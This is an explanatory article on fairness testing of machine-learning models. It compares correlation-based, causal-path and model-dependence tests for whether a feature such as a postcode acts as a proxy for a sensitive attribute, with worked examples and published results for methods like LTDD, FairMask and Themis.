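# Feature bias: correlation, causal paths and matched pairs as tests of whether a feature makes a model unfair

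## Feature bias and the problem of the test oracle

In software testing, feature bias is the property that makes an input column, such as a postcode, a source of unfairness in a machine-learning model. Banks, employers and courts use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. A developer can easily leave race or sex out of the inputs, but other columns often carry much of the same information. Researchers who test software for fairness disagree about when one of those columns makes a model unfair.

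A sensitive attribute is a characteristic that should not disadvantage anyone, such as sex, race or age. A feature is any other input column that a model trains on or reads. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a sensitive attribute. Most people can agree on whether a feature is a proxy once they have looked at the data, but they disagree about what it takes to prove the accusation that a feature is biased.

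### Amazon's delivery map

The standard example dates from April 2016, when Bloomberg reporters analysed where Amazon offered free same-day delivery to members of Prime, its paid subscription. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in a neighbourhood with the service, according to MIT Technology Review (2016). Fortune (2016) reported that in Boston, Amazon left out Roxbury, whose population was about 59% Black, but served all the surrounding ZIP codes. Bloomberg had no evidence that Amazon used race. According to GeekWire, a spokesman told the reporters that the company started with ZIP codes where many Prime members lived. Fortune's *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* (2016) reported that within weeks Amazon promised the service to every ZIP code in its 27 same-day cities.

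ZIP codes could stand in for race because most American cities are still segregated. Consumerist's *In 6 Cities, Amazon Same-Day Delivery Available In More White ZIP Codes* (2016) added that almost any quantity can be concentrated in one kind of ZIP code, and that a company may not notice this unless someone inside is looking for it.

The reporters didn't need inside information from Amazon to find the gap. Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016) describes how they joined census data to ZIP code boundaries and calculated the share of each group living inside the delivery area (96% of white people in Atlanta, for instance). This method can show unequal outcomes, but it doesn't identify the input that produced them.

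Research papers describe the Amazon case more confidently than the press did. *Fairway* (Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) and *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) both describe a trained model that inferred race from ZIP codes, while the press accounts describe a business rule about where subscribers lived. If the press was right, the feature behind the decisions was the density of Prime members, and the ZIP code was just the unit that Amazon made decisions about. So even in this textbook case, it is not obvious which feature should be considered biased.

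In December 2024 the District of Columbia sued Amazon for quietly ending its fastest deliveries to two predominantly Black ZIP codes while still charging residents for Prime (Hadero, 2024, *Lawsuit*). Amazon settled for $8.25 million in October 2026 (Rajaee, 2026, *Amazon to pay $8.25M to settle DC lawsuit over Prime deliveries*). The District argued that Amazon had deceived paying customers, which it could do without showing that a ZIP code is a biased feature.

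### Why a tester has no obvious oracle

A test oracle is the rule software testers use to distinguish correct behaviour from a fault. The oracle for a program that sorts numbers is easy to state, because the output has to be in order. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 100 papers on fairness testing, define a fairness bug as an imperfection that makes a system's actual fairness conditions differ from the required ones. The definition is sound, but whoever writes the requirements still has the hard task of deciding which fairness conditions to require.

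A tester cannot judge whether a single output is fair by looking at it alone. If a bank's model refuses an applicant, the tester has to compare that refusal with the decision on another applicant. Testers in other fields sometimes don't know the right answer either, so they check how outputs relate to each other. For example, someone testing a sine function may not know the value of sin(x) for some x, but can still check that it equals sin(π − x). A rule about how outputs should relate when inputs change is called a metamorphic relation. To test fairness this way, the tester changes an applicant's sex, leaves everything else the same, and expects the same decision.

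Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, ran this check with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs to get a probability. On census data where the task is to predict a high income, flipping race changed the prediction for 3% of rows and flipping sex changed it for 11%. On a Portuguese bank's marketing data, flipping age group changed it for 19%, the highest figure in the study. But flipping the sex column leaves job title, working hours and every other feature unchanged, including whatever information they carry about sex. A model that doesn't use the sex column therefore passes the check perfectly, however it uses the other features.

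The other difficulty is that the definitions of fairness conflict. Two of them will come up repeatedly:

- Statistical parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups.
- Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in the first group would repay but only 40 in the second. A perfect model approves exactly the people who would repay. It makes no errors in either group, so it meets equalized odds, but it fails statistical parity because it approves 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. To approve 50 from each group, the lender would have to refuse ten people in the first group who would repay and approve ten in the second who would not, which breaks equalized odds.

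Better engineering won't remove the conflict. Write TPR for the true positive rate, FPR for the false positive rate, and p for the share of a group that would repay. The group's approval rate is then TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p). If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different repayment shares p and q, their approval rates differ by (TPR − FPR) × (p − q). That is zero only if TPR equals FPR, which means the model is no better at picking out good payers than a lottery. (If p equals q the conflict disappears, but real data sets rarely oblige.)

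There are many more definitions to choose from. Chen and colleagues point out that IBM's open-source fairness toolkit alone has over 70 measurements. Someone still has to decide how large a gap counts as a bug, since requiring a gap of exactly zero would be too strict.

### Deleting the sensitive attribute

In 2020, Chakraborty and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of deleting the sensitive attribute. They removed it from both the training and test data in five public data sets: census incomes, criminal records from Broward County in Florida, German credit records, Taiwanese credit card defaults and heart patients. They report "almost no change in bias metrics", but give no figures for this step. Their metrics were the gap between groups in true positive rates, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

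Chen and colleagues use the result to introduce the search for biased features, and present the Amazon case as a similar discovery. The experimenters who obtained the result had also suspected correlated features, but after checking the correlations they decided that the bias came from elsewhere. They blamed the labels, which are the recorded past decisions from which the model learns, and built a method for removing suspect rows.

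Who is right depends partly on what one measures. Once the sensitive column is deleted, a model's decisions depend only on the remaining features. If those features, taken together, had the same distribution in both groups, the model would approve both groups at the same rate. Any remaining gap in approval rates must therefore come from differences between the groups in those features. Checking columns one at a time could miss these differences, because many features weakly associated with sex can together predict it well.

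Chakraborty and colleagues measured gaps in error rates, where the argument is weaker because the labels determine what counts as an error. If past decision-makers held women to a higher standard, the women with favourable labels will be stronger candidates on average than the men with favourable labels, and the two groups' error rates can differ even if no feature is related to sex. Unfair labels could therefore explain some of the gaps. The experiment does show that removing the sensitive column is not a fix. This gives a tester good reason to examine the other features, but it does not show that any of them makes the model unfair.

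### Three rules for accusing a feature

Chen and colleagues sort the existing work on testing for feature bias into three approaches in the part of their survey that covers oracles for data. The names below are shorthand for these approaches.

| Name | When a feature is suspect | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation oracle | It has a statistical association with a sensitive attribute | Regressions between the sensitive attribute and the features |
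| Path oracle | It lies on an unjustified causal path from a sensitive attribute to the outcome | A causal graph, and a measure of the effect along chosen paths |
| Matching oracle | It differs where matched members of two groups get different outcomes | A mapping that gives each person a counterpart in the other group, as in a method called FlipTest |

The survey defines the causal approach slightly differently, calling a feature biased if it has a causal relationship with unfair outcomes. Taken literally, this requires the tester to already know which outcomes are unfair. The causal-graph studies in this group avoid this circularity by starting from the sensitive attribute and tracing its effects towards the outcome. They count effects that pass through other features as indirect discrimination.

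In this part of the survey, Chen and colleagues present the three approaches side by side and don't say which is right. In a later part, on detecting feature bias, they begin with the correlation oracle as their definition. A data set has feature bias, they write, when some of its features correlate strongly with sensitive attributes and so become "the underlying source" of the software's unfairness. They then describe the causal and matching work under the same heading, though neither approach accepts correlation as enough. This may just be a slip of organisation in a long paper, but a reader who starts with the definition would think the dispute already settled.

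Saying that a feature becomes the source of unfairness also assumes something that correlation cannot establish. A feature passes a group's disadvantage on to a decision only if two links hold. The sensitive attribute must be linked to the feature in the world, as when families of different races live in different postcodes, and the model's output must depend on the feature, so that changing the postcode changes the score.

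For a model that adds up weighted features, the arithmetic is short. The gap between two groups' average scores is the sum, over all features, of

weight of the feature × difference between the groups' averages on that feature.

In a linear model, a feature's contribution to the gap between the groups' average scores is its weight times the difference between the groups' averages on that feature. A postcode column with a weight of zero therefore adds nothing, however segregated the city, and neither does a heavily weighted feature with the same average in each group. Contributions can also cancel, so a total of zero doesn't show that every feature contributes nothing. More complicated models have no such simple product, but a feature still contributes to the gap only if it is related to group and affects the model's output.

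The two links also change for different reasons. Retraining can remove a postcode's weight while the city stays as segregated as before. If people move house and the city becomes less segregated, the model can produce a smaller gap without any change to its weights.

### Observing a value and setting it

To talk about either link as a cause, researchers draw a causal graph, a diagram without loops whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. For example, a graph of a loan decision might have arrows from race to postcode, from race to income, and from income to the loan. It has no arrow from postcode to the loan, which means the lender doesn't use the postcode once it knows the income.

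To put numbers on the graph, suppose the town has two racial groups of equal size. In the first group, 80% live in the north and 70% earn enough for a loan. In the second, 20% live in the north and 30% earn enough. Within each group, income is unrelated to address, and the lender approves everyone who earns enough. Observing the postcode means looking up approval rates by area in the lender's records, where we would find that it approved 62% of applicants from the north (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%) and 38% of those from the south.

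Setting the postcode is different from observing it. If we write "north" in the postcode field of every application, change nothing else and run them all again, the lender approves 50%. If we write "south" instead, it still approves 50%. The postcode therefore caused none of the 24-point difference in the records, which appeared because race affects both where people live and what they earn. Statisticians write P(loan | postcode = north) for observing the postcode and P(loan | do(postcode = north)) for setting it.

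A tester who relied on correlation would flag the postcode column here, since 80% of one group and 20% of the other live in the north, but one who set the postcode directly would clear it. The lender still approves 70% of one group and 30% of the other, and in this graph the whole difference comes through income. Testers can calculate how much of an effect passes along a chosen path, which is called a path-specific effect. They can't calculate whether the difference is unfair, because that depends on whether a lender may use income.

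The answer also depends on whether one changes the postcode on a form or moves the family. If living in the north brings better schools and jobs, the graph needs an arrow from postcode to income. Moving people would then change their loans in time, even though changing the postcode on their forms would not.

### Testing the data or testing the model

Chen and colleagues classify feature bias under data testing, along with label bias (unfair recorded outcomes) and selection bias (a skewed sample). Data testing means checking the training set itself, whereas model testing means feeding inputs to a finished model and checking the outputs. Checking data is appealing because it can happen early. *FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a tool that lets a developer start a fairness check by right-clicking a data set in the code editor, on the grounds that most current tools require a finished model.

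Feature bias is hard to classify as a problem with the data alone. A table of training data shows how the sensitive attribute relates to the features. It also records past outcomes, so a tester can look for bias in past decisions. But it can't show how a feature relates to the output of a model that hasn't been trained yet.

In practice, data tests often use a model to get around this problem. The flipping test described above, which Chakraborty and colleagues use to check for biased labels, trains a logistic regression on the data and examines its predictions, even though they say bias can be found just by looking at the training data. They acknowledge that another model might give somewhat different results. The *FairLint-DL* pipeline also needs a network, because one of its steps traces bias to particular layers and neurons.

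A correlation test gives the same result for every model trained on the same data set, including models that put no weight on the feature. A test on a trained model applies only to that model, and the tester has to repeat it after each retraining.

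## Testing whether a feature correlates with a sensitive attribute

A correlation test requires only a data table that includes the sensitive attribute, without a trained model or causal graph. In *Training data debugging for the fairness of machine learning software*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of test into a repair method called LTDD (Linear-regression based Training Data Debugging). They consider biased features in the training data the root cause of unfairness. LTDD removes the part of each feature that correlates with the sensitive attribute, and the model learns from the rest.

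### How LTDD works

For each feature x, the tester fits a straight line:

x = a + b × s + error

Here, s is the sensitive attribute, a is the intercept and b is the slope. Suppose the feature is weekly working hours, and s is 0 for women and 1 for men. Then a is the women's average, and b is the men's average minus the women's. If four women work 30, 34, 38 and 42 hours and four men work 38, 42, 46 and 50, the averages are 36 and 44, so a is 36 and b is 8.

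Even if men and women in general work the same hours, a small sample of each will rarely have exactly the same average. LTDD therefore uses a Wald test to check whether the slope could be due to chance. This test divides the slope by its standard error, which estimates how much the slope would vary from one sample to another. If the true slope is zero, the ratio follows a t-distribution. Teaching notes from the University of Pennsylvania derive this by assuming that the relationship is linear and that the errors follow a bell curve. The t-distribution gives a p-value, the probability of getting a ratio at least this far from zero if the true slope is zero. LTDD treats the feature as biased if p is below 0.05.

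In the example, the standard error is 3.65 hours, the ratio is 2.19 and p is 0.07, so LTDD leaves working hours unchanged. Suppose the tester adds eight more people who work exactly the same hours as the first eight. The slope is still 8, but the standard error falls to 2.39 and p to 0.005, so LTDD now treats working hours as a biased feature.

LTDD then subtracts the fitted part from everyone's value:

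new x = x − (a + b × s)

The tester subtracts 36 from every woman's hours and 44 from every man's. A woman who works 42 hours now has a value of +6, and a man who works 42 hours has a value of −2. The column now records how much people work compared with others of their own sex, instead of their total hours. The tester then deletes the sex column and trains the model on the remaining data.

Both groups now average zero on this feature, so in a linear model it adds nothing to the gap between their average scores. But the model now treats two people from different groups differently even if they work the same hours, which a lender with a good reason to care about hours might not accept.

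New applicants' data needs the same subtraction. *FAIREDU* (Pham, Do and colleagues, 2024), which extends LTDD, applies it to each new case using the intercept and slopes from the training data. A lender using this method would have to ask every applicant's sex, even though the model does not take sex as an input.

### How well the repair works

Li and colleagues tested LTDD on nine data sets with three types of classifier. They report that it improved fairness more than four earlier methods, while reducing performance by a similar amount or less. Pham and colleagues reproduce the results for six tasks and name the four earlier methods in their table. Reweighing gives some rows more weight in training. Disparate Impact Remover adjusts feature values while keeping the ranking within each group. Fairway is Chakraborty and colleagues' row-removal method. Fair-SMOTE generates synthetic rows to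 balance the groups. The figures below are gaps between groups in the rate of favourable predictions, in percentage points.

| Task and sensitive attribute | No repair | LTDD | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, race | 9.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 (Reweighing) |
| Census incomes, sex | 16.6 | 2.7 | 0.2 (Fairway) |
| Reoffending in Broward County, race | 20.4 | 6.2 | 3.7 (Fair-SMOTE) |
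| Reoffending in Broward County, sex | 26.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (Fair-SMOTE) |
| Taiwanese credit card defaults, sex | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 (Reweighing) |
| Portuguese school results, sex | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.8 (Reweighing) |

LTDD removed more than two thirds of the gap in five of the six tasks and almost none in the other. Fairway's 0.2 is probably less impressive than it looks, because some Fairway models may have predicted a high income for nobody, which leaves no gap between the groups. That would explain why the same table gives no value for the ratio between the two groups' rates in that case.

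A later comparison is less flattering. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, ran seven methods on ten tasks with six types of model. LTDD improved fairness in 61.1% of cases, the lowest share of the seven, and the improvement was large in only 38.3%. On average it cut the gap in favourable predictions by 29.2%. It cut the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates by only 9.8%, and the gap in true positive rates by 3.1%. (Xiao and colleagues describe LTDD as a transfer learning method, which it isn't, but they say that they used the original authors' code.)

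LTDD does best on the gap in favourable predictions, which makes sense because it brings the groups' feature averages together without using the labels, and so pushes a model towards statistical parity. It isn't designed to equalise error rates, but the gap in them shrank a lot in some of the logistic regression runs by Pham and colleagues. On census incomes by sex, the average gap fell from 0.172 to 0.050. LTDD's arithmetic suits a linear model like logistic regression. The six types of model in the later comparison included tree-based models and a neural network, which can pick up patterns that a slope doesn't measure.

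### What a slope misses

A column that LTDD has repaired can still reveal everyone's sex. Suppose that 60% of the men in a data set are married but 20% of the women, and the column holds 1 for married and 0 for unmarried. LTDD subtracts 0.6 from every man's value and 0.2 from every woman's. Married men now have 0.4 and unmarried men −0.6, while married women have 0.8 and unmarried women −0.2. Both sexes average zero, so the column passes LTDD's test. But each of the four values belongs to only one sex, so a decision tree, which splits people by whether a value is above or below a threshold, could recover the sex column with three thresholds.

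The slope is also zero when a feature has the same average in both groups but a different spread or shape. That matters if a lender approves only people above a high cut-off, because a larger share of the more widely spread group will clear it. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that a linear method may leave some non-linear bias behind. They also report that Li and colleagues tried polynomial regression, which fits curves, and found that straight lines worked significantly better. This is weak reassurance for an attribute like sex, because if s can only be 0 or 1, then s² equals s and a curve fits no better than a straight line. Curves can matter for age in years, since a feature like income may rise until middle age and then fall.

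Testing one feature at a time can also miss features that together reveal a sensitive attribute. Suppose a sample has 100 men, 100 women and 100 features that are unrelated to each other. On each feature, the true average for men is higher by a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average). Guessing a person's sex from one feature would be right 54% of the time at best, but guessing from all 100 could be right 84% of the time. LTDD would miss about 70 of the features, because a difference of that size usually doesn't bring p below 0.05 in a sample this small. Those 70 would still be enough to guess correctly about 80% of the time.

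Some tests consider the features together instead. *Detecting Training Data Biases*, a student thesis, examines the correlation between each feature and the sensitive attribute while holding all the other features fixed. If a table contains both monthly and annual income, however, each will look harmless with the other held fixed, even if income is correlated with the attribute. *CryptoCredit* (2020) describes a method that fits one model of the outcome with the sensitive attributes and another without them, then uses a Wald test to see which features' weights have changed. If income gets a much larger weight when sex is removed, that weight probably reflects some of the effect previously attributed to sex. Unlike a test of the correlation between income and sex, this method also takes the outcome into account.

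The p-value depends on sample size as well as on the strength of the relationship. Chen and colleagues define feature bias as a strong correlation, but LTDD tests only whether the correlation differs from zero. If working hours have a standard deviation of 12 hours, a difference of about 14 minutes a week between men and women would count as bias in the census data, which has 32,650 men and 16,192 women. In a data set the size of the Portuguese school one, with 187 boys and 208 girls, the difference would have to be about 2.4 hours.

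Running many tests also produces false alarms. The medical data that Xiao and colleagues use has 42 features, so even if none were related to sex, a tester would expect to flag about two. These false alarms hardly matter for a repair, because LTDD subtracts very little when the slope is tiny. They matter more if the tester tells a colleague that a particular feature is biased.

### FairMask: predicting the attribute from the features

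In *FairMask*, Peng, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) train a model to predict the sensitive attribute from all the other features at once, using either regression or a decision tree. On the census data, the tree showed that men were more likely to have high capital gains and long working hours. This approach can catch features that reveal sex only in combination, but it makes it harder to tell which feature is responsible. For example, a tree that has already split people by working hours may not use job title, even if job title carries much of the same information.

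FairMask is also a repair. For each new applicant, it fills in the sex column with the predicted sex, regardless of their real sex, and passes the row to an already trained classifier. A lender therefore doesn't need to ask applicants their sex, which LTDD requires. The decision depends only on the other features, as it does when a tester deletes the sex column.

Peng and colleagues base FairMask on the conjecture that the sensitive attribute is "essentially irrelevant" to the right decision but may be correlated with other features that do matter. They infer that a model may use sex only because it stands in for features such as working hours and capital gains, so FairMask tries to put the emphasis back on those features. LTDD's reasoning is nearly the reverse, since it treats working hours as contaminated by sex and removes that influence. Both methods start from the same correlation between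 sex and hours, and because correlation is symmetric, it can't show which of them is right.

In making this conjecture, Peng and colleagues assume that the data set contains all the informative features. They admit that their explanation can fail, for instance when the sensitive attribute correlates only weakly with the other features. In that case, they believe, the attribute may contain information that nobody has collected, and the conflict between fairness and performance may be impossible to resolve. A simpler possibility is that past managers marked women down for being women, in which case sex would help to predict their decisions however complete the other columns were.

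### The case for using it anyway

None of these tests establishes that a correlated feature does harm, because the model may not use the feature, or the lender may be entitled to use it. *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning* (2023) treats a feature's importance to the model and its tendency to induce bias as separate properties, and a correlation with sex doesn't directly measure either.

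The best argument for the correlation oracle is that it requires little from the tester, who only has to run a regression on two columns of data. To use a causal graph, someone must decide which arrows to draw, and colleagues can disagree about every one. The correlation oracle is also fast. When Xiao and colleagues timed their methods over 20 runs of logistic regression on the census data, LTDD took 4 seconds, the same as training with no repair, while Fair-SMOTE took 196.

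In the experiments, using LTDD to repair the data for one sensitive attribute changed the three bias measures for the other by 1.5% or less, whereas Fair-SMOTE nearly doubled two of them.

Correlations are also worth checking because, once the sex column is gone, a gap in approval rates can only come from group differences in the other features. A good enough test could therefore rule out such a gap for a whole data set. LTDD's test can't do that, because it looks only at averages, one feature at a time, but it can give a developer a short list of columns to look at first. Researchers still compare other methods with LTDD and FairMask, as in *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026).

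### Several sensitive attributes at once

LTDD handles one sensitive attribute at a time, so a tester who repairs a data set for sex may leave the racial gap as it was or make it worse. FAIREDU, the extension by Pham and colleagues, regresses each feature on all the sensitive attributes together:

x = β₀ + β₁ × sex + β₂ × race + … + error

As in LTDD, the tester subtracts the fitted part if the Wald test gives a p-value below 0.05.

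Pham and colleagues compared FAIREDU with LTDD using logistic regression on seven data sets. They tested 15 combinations of data set and sensitive attribute on four fairness measures, and count 35 wins and 25 losses for FAIREDU in the 60 comparisons. Seven of those wins are ties to three decimal places, and without them FAIREDU leads 28 to 25. Even this near tie favours FAIREDU somewhat, because it repaired each data set once for all the attributes, while LTDD repaired it separately for each one.

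On the census data, the model's recall (the share of actual high earners it identifies) fell from 0.417 with no repair to 0.321 after FAIREDU. After LTDD, recall was 0.34 when the repair was for sex and 0.42 when it was for race.

Some gaps grew. In data on 411 students at a Vietnamese university, the average gap in error rates between men and women rose from 0.028 to 0.222 after LTDD and to 0.203 after FAIREDU. These figures are very unstable because only 49 of the students were women, or about seven in each test set.

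FAIREDU also assumes that the effects of the attributes are additive. In four groups of equal size, for example, Black women and white men might work 40 hours on average, and white women and Black men 44. Men and women would then have the same overall average, and so would Black and white people. Both slopes would be zero, so the regression would remove nothing. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not fully capture such interactions.

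### Correlation Tuning and the root cause

Xiao and colleagues' method, Correlation Tuning, reduces the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the label without changing the features. They measure this correlation with the phi coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when both groups have the same share of favourable labels. To lower it, they randomly pick people with favourable labels from the privileged group and record them as members of the other group.

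Suppose the records show that a lender approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The phi coefficient is

(60 × 60 − 40 × 40) / √(100 × 100 × 100 × 100) = 0.2

If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women were approved, relabelling 20 of the approved men as women removes the correlation between sex and approval. The records now show approvals for 40 of 80 men and 60 of 120 "women", or 50% of each group. A model trained on these records will tend to score women higher than one trained on the original records. In the experiments, the true positive rate for unprivileged groups rose by an average of 17.5%. The method changes only the sex column, so the model still needs each applicant's sex as an input to produce this improvement.

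Xiao and colleagues accept that other features can act as proxies, but say that the field lacks effective and convenient tools for analysing correlations among many variables. Their second version therefore searches for the share of people to relabel that best balances performance and fairness, instead of aiming for a phi coefficient of zero, so that the relabelling can offset whatever bias the features contribute. This version improved fairness in 97.8% of cases, compared with 90.6% for FairMask and 61.1% for LTDD. It reduced the gap in favourable predictions by 46.9% and the gap in true positive rates by 51.0%.

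A repair that lowers a disparity does not prove the diagnosis behind it, because repairs based on different diagnoses can all lower disparities. Four teams used the same census data and reported smaller disparities after their repairs, but each gave a different diagnosis. Li and colleagues say the root cause is biased features. Xiao and colleagues say they address bias at its root by tuning the correlation between attribute and label. Peng and colleagues call imbalanced training data one of the major root causes, and Chakraborty and colleagues blamed unfair labels when they built Fairway.

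Correlation Tuning is the hardest of the four to reconcile with the view that features cause the unfairness, because it closes much of the gap without altering any of them. It would also affect the result of LTDD's test. The men relabelled as women work long hours, which raises the women's average, so a test on the tuned records would probably find a weaker correlation between hours and sex, although nobody's hours had changed.

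## Testing whether the model's output depends on the feature

A correlation test measures the link between a feature and a sensitive attribute. The link between the feature and the model's output is easier to check, because a tester can run experiments on a model that nobody could run on people. As in the flipping test, the tester changes one value in an applicant's record, leaves the rest unchanged and runs the model again. If the output changes, the model depends on that value, at least for this applicant. The tester can easily repeat this thousands of times.

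### Themis: changing the sensitive attribute

*Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents Themis, a tool that automates these experiments. The tester supplies a program, the values each input can take, and the precision required. Themis generates random applicants and tries every other value of the sensitive attribute on each one. The causal discrimination score is the share of applicants for whom at least one of these changes alters the output. About 660 applicants are enough to estimate the score to within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence.

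Themis also calculates a group score, which is the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates among the groups. The two scores can differ widely. Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 models trained on census incomes or German credit records, 12 of which used methods designed to prevent discrimination. One was a decision tree built to avoid discriminating by sex. Its approval rates for men and women differed by only 0.5 percentage points, but changing an applicant's sex changed the decision 11.3% of the time. These changes helped almost as many people as they harmed, so they nearly cancelled out in the group score. The same tree had a causal score of 38.4% for race.

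A high score can also mislead. One model with no fairness constraint scored 98.1% for race and country together, but 0.05% for race alone. An applicant counts towards the score if at least one combination of race and country would change the output. If a model treats one rare combination differently, nearly everyone counts, because nearly everyone's record could be changed to that combination.

Like the flipping test, Themis detects no bias in a model that uses only proxies for the feature. Galhotra and colleagues give the example of a lender that uses income and savings but not age, in a population where older people have more of both. The causal score is zero, and so is the group score, which they prove can never exceed the causal score. Because Themis draws each value independently, its made-up older applicants are no richer than the younger ones.

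The tester can see the gap only by supplying applicants who resemble the lender's real customers. Galhotra and colleagues call a gap among such applicants apparent discrimination, but they did not evaluate this use of the tool. They also suggest that Themis could have caught Amazon's delivery gap before launch. If Amazon's software did not take race as an input, only the apparent discrimination score could have revealed the gap, and someone would first have had to look up the racial make-up of each ZIP code, as the Bloomberg reporters did.

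### Quantitative input influence: randomising one column

The same experiment works on any other column. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, replace each person's value for one feature with a value drawn at random from that column, and leave everything else alone. They then measure how much some quantity of interest changes. It can be one person's decision, a group's approval rate or the gap between two groups. For a gap, the calculation is

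influence of the feature = gap in the real data − gap after randomising the feature

In the town from earlier, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second live in the north, and 70% of the first and 30% of the second earn enough for a loan. A lender that approves only people who live in the north and earn enough would approve 56% of the first group (0.8 × 70%) and 6% of the second, a gap of 50 points. If the tester randomises the postcodes, half of each group has a northern one, so the approval rates become 35% and 15%. The gap falls to 20 points, so the postcode's influence on it is 30 points. By the same method, income's influence is 20 points. Randomising postcodes would not change the earlier lender's decisions, because that lender ignored them.

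For the gap between average scores in a linear model, this calculation gives the same result as multiplying the weight by the difference in averages. But randomising also works on models that have no weights to read.

Datta, Sen and Zick illustrate the method with a moving company that hires people who can lift heavy weights. Lifting ability, gender and hiring are all correlated, so a correlation test can't show which input the model uses. Randomising gender leaves the share of women hired at 20%, whereas randomising lifting ability raises it. Which input the model uses matters because the company may be able to defend a lifting requirement.

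Datta, Sen and Zick's further claim that any feature with a high influence on the gap must be a proxy isn't quite right for a single column. Suppose a model approves people who live and work in the same half of a city. Everyone in one group does so, and everyone in the other group commutes to the opposite half. In both groups, homes and workplaces are spread evenly between the halves. The gap is 100 points, and randomising home addresses would remove it, but you can't tell anything about a person's group from their home address unless you also know where they work.

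Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that matter. If a model approves only older people with high incomes, it will still refuse a young person with a low income when the tester changes only their age or only their income. In a model trained on census data, Datta, Sen and Zick found that for more than half of 19,537 people, no single feature had any influence on the prediction. They therefore randomise sets of features as well. To divide the influence among the features, they use the Shapley value, a method from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is how much it adds to the change in output when the features are randomised one after another, averaged over every possible order.

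Even if the postcode column has an influence of 30 points, deleting it and retraining the model may not narrow the gap by 30 points, because the retrained model may rely more on other columns that carry the same information. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes testing a fixed model's use of a feature from retraining the model without it.

### Searching for unknown suspects

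*Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning*, by Openja, Laberge and Khomh, describes a search that, unlike the two methods so far, doesn't start with a named attribute or group. It takes a trained model and a test set, and splits each feature's range into a low half and a high half. For a chosen share of the rows, it replaces the feature's value with a random one from the other half. It then compares the model's predictions before and after the change using four distance measures. One of them, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each prediction.

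Openja and colleagues call a feature potentially bias-inducing if the predictions change a lot. This definition doesn't mention groups, so it flags any feature that strongly affects the predictions. In the model that predicts heart disease, the features with the largest effects include the type of chest pain and the number of major vessels, which a doctor would presumably want it to use. Openja and colleagues leave it to experts to decide which influences are acceptable. Their method only gives those experts a list of influential features, so "bias" is too strong a word for what it finds.

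They also try to measure indirect effects by swapping a second feature that comes later in an assumed order of causes. In the Broward County criminal records, race had the smallest effect of five features when they swapped it alone. It ranked higher when they swapped it together with each of the others in turn (sex, age, prior convictions and the severity of the charge) and added up the results. But the indirect part of the calculation includes the effect of swapping the second feature, whether or not a change in race would have changed it. Swapping race and age together contributes 0.23 to race's total of 0.58, measured by total variation distance, although race does not determine age.

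Images need a different approach because they have no column for, say, hair length. In *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (2021), Li and Xu use a generator, a model that turns lists of numbers into pictures. They search for a hyperplane, a flat boundary in the space of those lists, that changes the classifier's output as much as possible when a picture is moved across it. A penalty stops the search from returning the attribute that the classifier is supposed to recognise, or one already known to be biased. A person then compares the pictures generated during the move and names what has changed. Li and Xu found attributes in object and scene classifiers that people would easily overlook. As with the swapping method, someone still has to decide whether the classifier should use the attribute.

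### Proxy use: requiring both links

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) calls the two links capacity and use, and requires both for proxy discrimination. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues had already built a test on this idea in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017). By their definition, a model has proxy use of race if some step in its calculation is associated with race and can change the output.

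They look at steps in the model's computation instead of input columns because a model may build a proxy from several inputs or from part of one. In the commuting example, neither address alone reveals a person's group, but the step that checks whether the two match reveals it perfectly.

Four of the cases below are based on their examples of a bank, and the fifth is the lender that ignored postcodes.

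| What the lender does | Is the step associated with race? | Does it affect the decision? | Gap in offers? | Proxy use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lends only in mostly white ZIP codes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lends in a mix of ZIP codes unrelated to race | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lends to keen applicants in white ZIP codes and reluctant ones in Black ZIP codes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
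| Has postcodes on file but looks only at income | Yes | No | Yes, through income | No, for the postcode |

The fourth lender disguises what it does. If half of each group is keen on a loan, both groups get offers at the same rate, but the offers to Black applicants go to people who will probably turn them down. A tester who measures only the gap in offers can't tell this lender from the third one. Datta and colleagues therefore require access to the model's code, so they can examine the step that sorts the ZIP codes.

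The association has to hold in both directions. A full ZIP code may predict a person's race, but race doesn't predict which of many ZIP codes the person lives in, so the ZIP code is not a perfect proxy. A step that checks whether the ZIP code's residents are mostly white can be a perfect proxy. Without this condition, the third lender would also meet the definition, even though it uses ZIP codes in a way that has nothing to do with race.

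Perfect proxies are rare, so Datta and colleagues also define a strength of association between a step X and a sensitive attribute Z:

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

H measures uncertainty in bits. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains when Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 if X and Z are unrelated. Influence is the probability that the decision would change if the step's result were replaced with that of another randomly chosen person. The tester sets a threshold for each number and flags any step that exceeds both.

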